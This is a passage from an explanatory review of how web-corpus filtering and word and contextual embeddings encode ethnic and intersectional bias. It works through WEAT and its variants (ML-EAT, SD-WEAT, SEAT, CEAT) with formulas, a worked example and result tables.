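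*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages used to train the language model T5. One of the filters used to build C4 deletes any page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. The researchers sorted pages by dialect with a program based on tweets and census data. The filter had deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of what was left. Many of the deleted pages were harmless. In a sample of 100,000, only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual material, while others dealt with medicine, law or religion.

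The dialect figures are less reliable than they look, because the program often mislabels text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check C4 pages that the same program had labeled African American. Even among texts labeled with at least 90% confidence, the annotators found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rap artists' names. The true share of the dialect may therefore be even lower than 0.07%, and the 42% partly describes pages that weren't in the dialect. The program labeled similarly small shares of other collections as African American, from 0.007% of RedPajama to 0.18% of the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues compared were more likely to keep white mainstream English than the dialect.

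The word list removed mentions of sexual orientations at a higher rate than mentions of ethnic groups. For ethnic groups, it probably removed more of what members write themselves, including ordinary talk about friends and family, than of what others write about them. The vectors for their names would then depend more on text by outsiders.

The choice of sites matters for the same reason. In C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on T5 also linked "Jewish" to positive answers more often than "Arab" (67.1% against 37.0%). Dodge and colleagues present this as a correlation because they didn't train a model on different text to see whether the gap would change.

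Filters also favour pages from some parts of the world. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made the sites and where, then applied ten common filters to a page from each site. A language detector called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed languages. Others were in English, but the detectors mistook the names of people, products and places for a foreign language. Such filters can therefore remove pages where foreign names appear in ordinary English.

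The "quality" filters gave different results. Developers train them to recognise text that resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users link to. Lucy and colleagues found that a page's topic often affected its score more than its region did. For instance, filters trained to recognise text like that on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave news sites higher scores. A country's wealth had no significant effect.

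None of these three studies trained embeddings with and without the deleted pages, so it is unclear how far filtering moves the vectors of ethnic names.

### Arab and Western names in Arabic

Research on Arabic suggests that adding more text about a group isn't enough to correct this bias. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) introduced CAMeL-2, a collection of 58,086 names of people, places, dishes, drinks, authors, sports clubs and places of worship, each in both Arabic and English. Native Arabic speakers marked the names as Arab or Western. The collection also has 367 social media passages with a gap where a name belongs. CAMeL-2 extends CAMeL, an Arabic-only benchmark from 2024 that showed language models favouring Western names even in Arabic.

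In many of the passages only an Arab name makes sense, such as "I was in the Arab city of ___ a few days ago". For these, Naous and Xu use CAMeL's *Cultural Bias Score*, which shows how often a model finds a Western name more probable than an Arab one:

$$\text{CBS}(a)=\frac{1}{K\,M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j\mid c_k)>P(a\mid c_k)\right]$$

Here *a* is an Arab name, the *b*s are *M* Western names of the same type, and the *c*s are *K* passages. The term in brackets is 1 if the Western name is more probable and 0 otherwise. Four passages and five Western names give 20 comparisons, so if the Western name is more probable in 12 of them, the score is 60%. An ideal model would score close to 0%, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%.

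The models had better (lower) scores in English than in Arabic for almost every type of name, and the English scores for people and places fell to between 15% and 30%. The exception was food and drink, where scores were high in both languages. A weakness of the measure is that probabilities also depend on tokenization. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models give systematically lower probabilities to strings split into several pieces, so part of a score may reflect how the tokenizer split the names.

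The problem extends beyond Arabic. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test in nine Asian languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Urdu. Four models assigned the Western name a higher probability in 30–40% of cases, even when it didn't suit the passage.

In a second test, models had to pick out the name from a longer passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters.

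| | Arab names, in Arabic | Western names, in Arabic | Arab names, in English | Western names, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

The Arab names and passages were the same in both languages, so the wider gap in Arabic can't come from the choice of examples. Naous and Xu looked for causes by counting how often each name occurs in mC4, a public web collection used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text. As expected, models did badly on many names that occurred fewer than ten times, and they did best on names that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. But accuracy in Arabic dropped steeply for names that occurred more than a million times.

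Many of the most frequent Arab names are also everyday words. "Makloube", a rice dish, also means "flipped", and one place name also means "proposed". English has a few such names, like Mark, but capital letters usually distinguish them from the ordinary word, and Arabic has no capitals. Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning. Among the most frequent Arab place names, the largest models answered correctly nearly 90% of the time when the name had one sense, but at best about 70% when it had several. Llama's accuracy fell to 40–60% for countries where many place names are ordinary words, and was highest for countries such as the Comoros, where the names come from another language.

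Farsi, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish also use Arabic script, and multilingual models learn from all of these languages together. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for example, has the same spelling as the Farsi word for "weight". The more often an Arab place or dish name occurred in these other languages, the worse the models did. The effect was weaker for people's names, probably because speakers of these languages use many of the same names.

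**Tokenization.** Models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially if the token was also an everyday word. This looks like the reverse of the American pattern, where the names that get split are the rarer and less privileged ones. In Arabic, a name often gets its own token because the everyday word is common. The name and the word then start from the same vector, as with "Virginia" in a static embedding. Splitting a name into several tokens helped. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies also did better than those with very large ones, which merge more everyday words into single tokens.

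Naous and Xu tested models' predictions and answers but did not measure the distances between their vectors. They also compared existing models without retraining any, so they couldn't fully separate the three causes, which often affect the same names. Their counts include every use of a word, so a place name that is also an everyday word may count as frequent even if it rarely refers to the place. Adding more Arabic web text would add more of those everyday uses too. The results for AceGPT, a version of Llama with extra Arabic training, show both the value and the limits of more data. In Arabic, it identified Arab dishes more often than Western ones (88.6% against 79.5%), but it still did worse on Arab places than on Western ones (78.6% against 90.0%).

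## The Word Embedding Association Test step by step

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two groups of names and produces a single number. A researcher supplies four lists. Two contain *target words*, which stand for the groups, such as European American and African American first names. The other two contain *attribute words*, such as pleasant words ("love", "peace") and unpleasant ones ("murder", "filth"). Caliskan and colleagues use lists because most words have several meanings, so comparing any two single words gives a noisy result.

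### From cosines to an effect size

Call the lists of target words X and Y, and the lists of attribute words A and B. The first step gives every target word *w* an association:

$$s(w,A,B)=\overline{\cos}(w,A)-\overline{\cos}(w,B)$$

The bar stands for an average over all the words in a list, so the association is the name's average cosine similarity with the pleasant words minus its average cosine similarity with the unpleasant words. A positive result means the name is closer to the pleasant words. Here is an example with two names per group and invented numbers:

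| Name | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Greg | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Lakisha | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Jamal | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The *test statistic* adds up the associations in each group and subtracts one total from the other:

$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the association of the word *x*, with A and B left out for brevity. In the example, the test statistic is (0.10 + 0.06) − (0.02 − 0.02) = 0.16. The two groups must have the same number of names, because a longer list would tend to have a larger total.

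The *effect size*, *d*, uses averages instead of totals and divides by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The group means are 0.08 and 0, so they differ by 0.08. The mean of all four associations is 0.04, and their standard deviation is √((0.06² + 0.02² + 0.02² + 0.06²)/4) = 0.045. This makes *d* about 1.79.

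That is close to the maximum of 2, which *d* reaches when all the names within a group have the same association, because the standard deviation is then half the gap between the groups. Psychologists' usual effect size, Cohen's *d*, has no maximum because it normally divides by the spread *within* the groups. That spread is 0.02 in the example, which would give a Cohen's *d* of 4. The usual labels for Cohen's *d* (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) therefore apply only roughly to WEAT, especially for high scores.

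Halving WEAT's *d* gives the correlation between a name's group and its association. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in names' associations that group membership accounts for. In the example, that share is (1.79/2)², or 80%.

The printed formula doesn't specify which kind of standard deviation to use. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for: On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, report that Caliskan and colleagues' code divides the squared deviations by one less than the number of words. In the example, this lowers *d* to 1.55 and its ceiling to 1.73. With 64 names the ceiling is 1.98, so the choice makes little difference for lists of realistic length.

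A more serious limitation is that *d* doesn't measure the size of the raw difference. If every association in the example were a tenth as large, the means would differ by only 0.008, but the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and *d* would still be 1.79. A high *d* means that the two groups of names overlap little, but they may still be very close together.

### The p-value

The *p-value* shows how easily a random grouping of the same names could produce so large a difference. The researcher pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and computes the test statistic for each split. Four names allow six splits:

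| Names in the first group | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| Emily, Greg | 0.16 |
| Emily, Lakisha | 0.08 |
| Emily, Jamal | 0 |
| Greg, Lakisha | 0 |
| Greg, Jamal | −0.08 |
| Lakisha, Jamal | −0.16 |

Only the real grouping reaches 0.16, so the p-value, the chance that a random split gives a result at least that large, is 1/6, or about 0.17. No set of four names can give a lower p-value, because the real grouping is always one of the six splits. Even the largest possible *d* would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight names per group there are 12,870 splits, and the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

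Caliskan and colleagues' printed formula counts only splits with a statistic *larger* than the real one, which would make the p-value in the example zero. May and colleagues also count ties, which is safer with short lists.

With 32 names per group, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ splits, too many to check. Caliskan and colleagues' code draws 100,000 of them at random, fits a normal curve to the results and reads the p-value off the curve's tail. The curve let them report p-values as low as 10⁻⁸, although counting 100,000 splits can't establish a p-value below about 10⁻⁵. May and colleagues found that the normal curve didn't always fit their data, so they counted splits directly.

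Caliskan and colleagues write that the test permutes the attribute words, but their formula regroups the target words. The software described in *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024) also regroups the target words and keeps the attribute words fixed. A low p-value is therefore not evidence that a different list of pleasant words would give the same result. As an alternative, the software can draw new samples from all four lists, with replacement, and report a 95% interval for the raw difference. This interval also reflects the choice of attribute words.

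### Results for European American and African American names

Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from published experiments and used GloVe vectors that other researchers had already trained. This left them little room to choose words that would give the result they expected.

Their first ethnic test used two groups of names from the original Implicit Association Test (IAT), one including Adam and Harry and the other including Alonzo and Jamel, along with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. After the deletions, each group had 32 names, and *d* was 1.41.

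The other two tests used names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. The two economists had sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be invited to interview. Caliskan and colleagues again deleted rare names, which reduced each list from 18 names to 16. The effect size was 1.50 with the same 50 attribute words, and 1.28 with a revised list of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words.

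The table compares these results with the harmless test of flowers and insects. *Replication Replication*, a guide that reruns the tests on the same GloVe vectors, gives the test statistics. Dividing them by the number of words per group gives the raw differences in the table.

| Test | *d* in people (IAT) | *d* in GloVe | Raw difference in GloVe | *d* in word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.090 | 1.54 |
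| Original IAT names | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.051 | 0.58 |
| Résumé names, 50 attribute words | – | 1.50 | 0.045 | 1.24 |
| Résumé names, 16 attribute words | – | 1.28 | 0.057 | 0.72 |

The résumé names and the flower test have the same *d* of 1.50, but the raw difference between white and Black names is only half that between flowers and insects. The *d* values match because the associations of the names are also only half as spread out. Of the two résumé tests, the one with the short attribute lists has the lower *d* but the larger raw difference.

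The short lists also show that words for crime and poverty can't explain the whole skew. The long unpleasant list contains "murder", "assault", "jail" and "poverty", so a high score might reflect only that African American names appear more often in reports about crime or hardship. The short unpleasant list has none of these words, only more general ones such as "awful", "nasty" and "failure", and the test still finds a difference between the two sets of names.

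The names raise two problems. Caliskan and colleagues deleted the rare African American names, which limited the test to the more common ones. They also deleted European American names at random, which made the lists equally long but did not equalise how often the names occur. A later section explains how frequency can distort the scores. The second problem is that the résumé list includes "Kenya", whose vector, learned from web text, mostly reflects the country.

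The word2vec vectors, trained on Google News, gave weaker results. All three ethnic tests were significant, but for the original IAT names *d* fell from 1.41 to 0.58. Group membership accounts for about half of the variation between names in GloVe but only about 9% in word2vec. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the news text was roughly a tenth of the size of the web text, so counts for uncommon names were noisier. That may well be the reason, although news and web pages could also differ in how they portray the two groups. Both sets of vectors are skewed in the same direction, but the size of the skew clearly isn't a fixed property of English.

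#### Why the scores are not comparable with human ones

Caliskan and colleagues report the human effect sizes beside their own but warn against comparing them directly, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. In an IAT, the effect size depends on how much reaction times vary, and the p-value indicates whether a result would hold for other participants. In WEAT, both depend on how much the names on the list differ from each other. The 1.41 for GloVe therefore doesn't mean that the vectors are more biased than the 26 people who scored 1.17.

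Caliskan and colleagues present the résumé result as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain why employers favoured some names. The names that did worse with employers in the experiment, none of whom used embeddings, also have less pleasant associations in text. This fits the implicit bias explanation, but it would fit equally well if employers and writers had both absorbed the attitudes of the society around them.

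### Scores for one group at a time

Like the IAT, WEAT measures only the difference between two groups' associations. It can't show whether African American names are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, or are pleasant but less so than European American names. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini found the second pattern when they compared the same names with long lists of emotion words.

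Caliskan and colleagues also devised a score for a single word, as part of what they call the Word Embedding Factual Association Test:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\overline{\cos}(w,A)-\overline{\cos}(w,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

The numerator is the association from the first step of WEAT. The denominator is the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words, so the calculation doesn't use a second group of target words. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 names that both men and women use, with female words as A and male words as B. In *Replication Replication*'s rerun of this test, "Kelly" scores 0.99, "Jamie" 0.08 and "Jesse" −0.62. In Caliskan and colleagues' own analysis, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census.

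Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, extended this idea to whole groups. Their Multilevel Embedding Association Test reports results at three levels:

- **Level 1** is the ordinary WEAT effect size.
- **Level 2** gives each group its own effect size. It first averages each attribute word's cosines with all the names in the group. It then subtracts the mean for the unpleasant words from the mean for the pleasant words, and divides by the standard deviation over all the attribute words. The p-value comes from shuffling the attribute words. For a group of one name, this is the single-word score above.
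- **Level 3** gives the four average cosines behind the result, with their standard deviations, and doesn't subtract or rescale anything.

At level 2, each group can lean significantly towards A, towards B or towards neither, so there are nine possible patterns. Wolfe and colleagues applied the method to the ten original tests on GloVe. The table shows five of these tests, with asterisks marking significant results. The last two columns give average cosines with pleasant and then unpleasant words.

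| Test | Level 1 | Level 2, first group | Level 2, second group | Level 3, first group | Level 3, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.13 |
| European and African American names (IAT) | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.12, 0.09 | −0.01, 0.00 |
| The same groups, résumé names, 50 attribute words | 1.49* | 0.35 | −0.39 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.00, 0.01 |
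| The same groups, résumé names, 16 attribute words | 1.28* | 1.12* | 0.63 | 0.18, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.02 |

Flowers lean towards pleasant words and insects towards unpleasant ones, the pattern most people would expect behind a high WEAT score. Only one other test, which compares musical instruments with weapons, shows this pattern. Young and old people's names both lean towards pleasant words, young people's names more strongly. In two of the three ethnic tests, neither group of names has a significant association of its own. In the third, European American names lean towards pleasant words, and African American names do too, but not significantly.

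In the test with the original IAT names, European American names were closer than African American names even to the *unpleasant* words (average cosine 0.09 against 0.00), but they were closer still to the pleasant words. So when researchers describe African American names as closer to unpleasant words, they mean relative to pleasant words. The African American names have average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with every list, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to a shortage of text that mentions them.

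The original finding still holds despite these results, because WEAT tests whether the two groups differ, and they do. The level 2 test is also not very sensitive. Pleasant words as different as "diploma" and "caress" can have very different cosines with the same names, and that spread can easily hide a small average difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. But the results show that a *d* of 1.41 doesn't prove that African American names are, on their own, closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones.

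The same caution applies to studies of change over time. Wolfe and colleagues tested whether maths words are closer to male words, and arts words to female words, in vectors trained on books from different decades. WEAT's *d* was 0.07 around 1960 and 1.25 in the 1990s. This increase alone isn't strong evidence that the stereotype returned, because the 1990s scores at level 2 were only 0.38 for maths and −0.18 for arts, and neither was significant.

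### Mixing the attribute words

WEAT is also limited to attribute words that fall into two opposing lists. Gender words can be divided this way, but words for ages, regions or several ethnic groups can't. *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* (Gray, Milanova and Wu, 2024) proposes SD-WEAT, a version that doesn't need opposing lists. It pools all the attribute words, draws four at random, assigns two to each side and calculates *d*. The score is the standard deviation of *d* over 100 such draws.

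The average of the 100 values should be near zero, since the words are assigned to sides at random. The standard deviation is large if the two groups of target words often differ in how they relate to the words drawn. For the name lists, *d* will be strongly positive when a draw puts "love" and "happy" against "murder" and "jail", and strongly negative when the sides are reversed.

On GloVe, the three ethnic tests scored 1.00, 0.96 and 0.98, and the flower test scored 1.00. Across all ten original tests, the scores correlated with WEAT's at 0.786. The two résumé tests scored closer together than they did under WEAT (1.50 and 1.28), and Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that the method depends less on the choice of attribute words.

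However, a standard deviation is never negative, so the score can't show which group has the more pleasant names. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because two lists of names will differ somewhat on almost any words. Gray and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with attribute words drawn at random from the whole GloVe vocabulary. The ethnic scores were significantly higher than this baseline, but the seemingly substantial score of 0.69 for maths and arts with gender words was lower than random words typically produced.

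Gray and colleagues suggest that SD-WEAT could compare more than two ethnic groups at once, but they leave this for future work. The target words must still form two lists, so the ethnic groups would have to be attributes. For example, a researcher could use pleasant and unpleasant words as targets and draw attributes from a pool of Asian, Black and white names. The score would show that the names differ in pleasantness, but the researcher would have to examine individual draws to find out which groups account for the difference.

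### Searching for biases without prepared lists

These methods can find only biases that somebody thought to test for. A researcher in the United States may never think to check Indian surnames for caste bias. Swinger and colleagues developed a program that takes an embedding and a long list of names, and automatically finds both the groups and the words associated with them.

It relies on a version of WEAT for any number of groups *n*:

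$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar X_i-\mu)\cdot(\bar A_i-\bar{\mathcal A})$$

Here X̄ᵢ is the average vector of the names in group *i*, after scaling every vector to length 1, and μ is the average over all groups. Āᵢ is the average vector of the words matched with that group, and 𝒜̄ is the average of all candidate words. A group adds to the total if its names differ from the other names in the same direction as its words differ from the other words. With two groups of equal size, *g* is the WEAT test statistic divided by twice the number of names per group. In the example with Emily and Jamal, *g* is 0.16/4 = 0.04.

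The program works in four steps:

1. Sort the names into 12 clusters of similar vectors.
2. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories in the same way. These turn out to be topics such as food, occupations and sports.
3. Within each category, assign every word to the cluster of names it is closest to, then keep the three words that lean most towards each cluster.
4. Test whether each match between a cluster and its three words is stronger than chance would produce.

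The last step can't use WEAT's ordinary p-value because the program has searched thousands of words for the strongest matches, and such a search will always find some. Swinger and colleagues instead rotate all the name vectors together by a random amount, which preserves the names' positions relative to each other but scrambles their positions relative to the words. The program then repeats the search. After 10,000 rotations, the p-value is the proportion of rotations in which the best match was at least as strong as the one found with the original vectors. A further correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

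With 12 clusters and 64 categories, at most 768 matches could be significant. Swinger and colleagues found 235 in word2vec, 160 in fastText (another program for static embeddings) and 442 in GloVe. In word2vec, a cluster that was 70% Hispanic by census data matched "leftist", "drug traffickers" and "undocumented" in a category of political words. Among words for crime, a cluster including Jamell and Demetrius matched "aggravated robbery" and "aggravated assault", while one including Lucien and Antonia matched "tax evasion".

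The method compares words within a category, so in the crime example it finds which crimes a cluster is closest to. It doesn't show whether that cluster is closer to crime in general than other clusters are.

To find out whether the matches reflected known stereotypes, Swinger and colleagues showed the 12 strongest sets from each embedding to US crowd workers. The workers guessed which cluster each trio of words would stereotypically belong to, choosing from about eight clusters on average. Their most common choice agreed with the program's for 72% of the trios from word2vec, 80% from fastText and 48% from GloVe, all far above chance. GloVe produced the most matches and the lowest agreement, so many of its associations may be real patterns in the text that people don't recognise as stereotypes. The workers weren't typical, however, because to take part they had to assign more than half of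 a sample of names to the right cluster, and only 37% of attempts succeeded.

The program would also miss any group without distinctive names. It found no Asian American cluster among first names, even when Swinger and colleagues allowed many more clusters, perhaps because many Asian American parents choose first names that are common among other Americans. When the researchers used surnames instead, a largely Asian cluster appeared, with names such as Yu, Feng and Nakamura.

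Swinger and colleagues also checked whether the associations remain without the names. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". The program had matched "hostess" and "volleyball" with a mostly female cluster of names, and "cab driver" and "cornerback" with a mostly male cluster in which a third of the names' bearers were Black. Of 2,713 such combinations, 99% showed the same kind of link between words from different categories. Part of this agreement results from the method, because the program picks words that are associated with the same names. Even so, a system that matches applicants to jobs could rank two people differently because of the college sports on their résumés, even with their names deleted.

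## Association tests for sentences and for words in context

WEAT needs one vector for each word, but a contextual model such as BERT or GPT-2 has a different vector for "Jamal" in every sentence. These models learned from running text and handle isolated words badly, so entering the name on its own is not a good solution. Even for the harmless test of flowers and insects, *d* is 1.50 in GloVe but only 0.22 in BERT when each input is a single word.

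The three main solutions all put the words into sentences. They differ in whether the sentences are invented or real, and in whether the test uses the vector of the whole sentence or of the word.

### Bland template sentences

May, Wang and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). They put each name into eight sentences that reveal almost nothing about the person, such as "This is Jamel." and "Jamel is here." They put the pleasant and unpleasant words into similar sentences, such as "This is evil." The model turns each sentence into one vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

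With the original IAT names, *d* was 0.52 for averaged GloVe vectors. Two models built to produce sentence vectors scored higher, InferSent at 1.07 and GenSen at 0.97. All three results were significant after correction for the number of tests. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored 0.32, which was significant only before the correction. The contextual models ELMo (−0.38), GPT (0.19) and BERT (0.05) showed no significant bias.

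May and colleagues warn against concluding that the contextual models are less biased, because SEAT can detect a bias but can't show that there isn't one. They also found signs that the test was failing. The three ethnic tests have similar content, and the ones with shorter word lists should give weaker evidence. In ELMo, the p-values instead fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001 as the lists got shorter. The researchers concluded that ELMo doesn't represent the sentences in each list as examples of one concept, so a result may not hold for other names or templates.

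Template sentences also change the statistics. For the averaged GloVe vectors, *d* was 1.41 with single words and 0.52 with sentences, although the word vectors were the same. This is probably in part because the templates add variation between sentences that is unrelated to the names, which increases the standard deviation in the formula for *d*. The templates also turn 32 names into 256 sentences, and the permutation test treats the eight sentences about Jamel as separate items, so the p-values can be lower than 32 names would justify.

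### The name's own vector

A sentence vector may not summarise the sentence well. For BERT, researchers usually take the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which the model was trained to use to predict whether two passages followed each other. For GPT and GPT-2, they take the vector of the last token, which the model was trained to use to predict the next word. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the SEAT templates but used the vector of the name instead of the sentence vector.

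The table shows *d* for the original IAT names. The first column gives the SEAT results above, and the other two give Tan and Celis's results.

| Model | Sentence vector, SEAT | Sentence vector, rerun | Name's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| ELMo | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| BERT, base size | – | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| BERT, large size | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT | 0.19 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
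| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | – | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | – | −0.30 | 1.22 |

The two kinds of vector often give different results. In the larger GPT-2, the sentence vectors lean slightly towards African American names, while the names' own vectors lean strongly the other way. In the large BERT, the sentence vectors show the bigger gap. Across all the contextual models and all types of bias, Tan and Celis counted 93 cases where at least one kind of vector gave a significant result. Only the word's own vector did so in 34 of these, only the sentence vector in 24, and both in 35. They recommend using both.

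The two studies also report different values for the large BERT model, 0.05 in one and 1.04 in the other, although the sentence vectors should be the same. The cause is unclear. For GPT, the two teams used different software.

Ethnic bias was more common than gender bias in most of the contextual models. There were 31 ethnic tests, including tests of competence and likability, with each kind of vector counted separately. Of these, 58% were significant in both versions of BERT, 42% in both versions of GPT-2, 39% in GPT and 10% in ELMo. Only 12% of the gender tests were significant in the large version of BERT.

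Two details of the method make these results harder to interpret. Tan and Celis report that no negative score was significant, but their p-value counts only differences in the expected direction, so a negative score could not have been significant. They also used the vector of the first piece of any name that the tokenizer splits. GPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so this vector contains no information about the rest of the name. If a tokenizer split both "Latisha" and "Latoya" after "Lat", the two names would have the same vector in the same template. Since tokenizers split Black Americans' names more often, part of the gap in these models may come from comparing whole names with fragments.

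### Natural sentences and a combined effect size

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dispensed with templates. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses sentences from Reddit comments posted in 2014:

1. For every target and attribute word, collect sentences that contain it and compute the word's vector in each.
2. Pick one of these vectors at random for every word, and calculate WEAT's *d*.
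3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into one.

Sampling is necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of words. Twenty words with two sentences each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

The last step borrows a *random-effects model* from meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining studies. Such a model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, as a drug's effect might differ between hospitals. Here each random draw of sentences counts as a study. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

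$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2}$$

Here dᵢ is the effect size in draw *i*, Vᵢ is the variance of the target words' associations within that draw, and σ² estimates how much the true effect size varies between draws.

In practice the weights should be almost equal. Suppose the associations have a standard deviation of 0.05, so Vᵢ is 0.0025, and the effect sizes vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, so σ² is 0.09. The weight is then 1/0.0925, or 10.8, and doubling Vᵢ lowers it only to 10.5. The combined number is therefore close to the plain average of *d* over random Reddit contexts. An average near zero could mean the names have no association in any context, or opposite ones in different contexts.

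The table shows some of the results. The first three rows are the ethnic tests, the next two are harmless comparisons, and the last two compare minority women with European American men.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IAT names | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Résumé names, 50 attribute words | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| Résumé names, 16 attribute words | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
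| Flowers and insects | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| African American women, stereotype words | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Mexican American women, stereotype words | 1.31 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

Guo and Caliskan count eight of the 12 ethnic results as significant and in line with the stereotype, but only three of the eight have effect sizes above 0.2, and others are as low as 0.01 and 0.02. The p-values help little in judging the size of the bias, because they reflect how precisely the study estimated the average effect, and a researcher can always make that estimate more precise by drawing more samples. Five of the study's results were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000.

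GPT-2's scores on ethnic names are weak evidence of low bias, although Guo and Caliskan describe it as the least biased of the four models. GPT-2 also scores close to zero on flowers and insects, and below zero on instruments and weapons, where the other models score around 1 or higher. The test therefore fails to detect in GPT-2 even that people write more pleasantly about violins than about rifles. The scores for GPT are more informative, because they show both harmless associations clearly and almost no ethnic one.

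A simpler method is to average a word's vectors over several sentences and run the ordinary WEAT on the averages. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, did this with up to 20 Wikipedia sentences per word. In the smaller GPT-2, the original IAT names scored 1.24, or 0.57 after a correction for anisotropy (the crowding of vectors into a few directions, covered in the next section). The same test on the same model had given −0.14 with sentence vectors, 0.63 with the name's own vector in a template, and −0.19 with CEAT. A contextual model therefore has no single WEAT score, and models can be meaningfully compared only if the same method was used for all of them.

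### People who belong to two groups

A test of Black people's names and a test of women's names can both miss stereotypes about Black women. Such stereotypes are called *intersectional*. *Unequal Representations* (2020) found that GloVe and BERT both represent "female" as implicitly white and "Black" as implicitly male, so Black women are marginal in both categories.

May and colleagues tested for the American stereotype of the "angry Black woman". They compared 15 names typical of white women with 15 typical of Black women, using words such as "loud", "hostile" and "domineering" and their opposites. In template sentences, *d* was 0.62 for averaged GloVe vectors, 0.98 for InferSent and 1.05 for GenSen, all significant after correction. For GPT and BERT, *d* was slightly below zero. When Tan and Celis reran the test, base-size BERT scored 1.62 with sentence vectors and 1.34 with the names'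 own vectors, while GPT scored −0.82 and 1.04 respectively.

Tan and Celis also compared white men's names with those of three other groups, using pleasant and unpleasant words. With the large BERT's sentence vectors, *d* was 1.05 for Black men, −0.05 for white women and 1.68 for Black women. All but one of the significant results for Black women were larger than the corresponding results for Black men and white women. This suggests that Black women's names are at a greater disadvantage than Black men's. Separate gaps for ethnicity and gender could add up to the same result, so the comparison doesn't show a bias specific to Black women.

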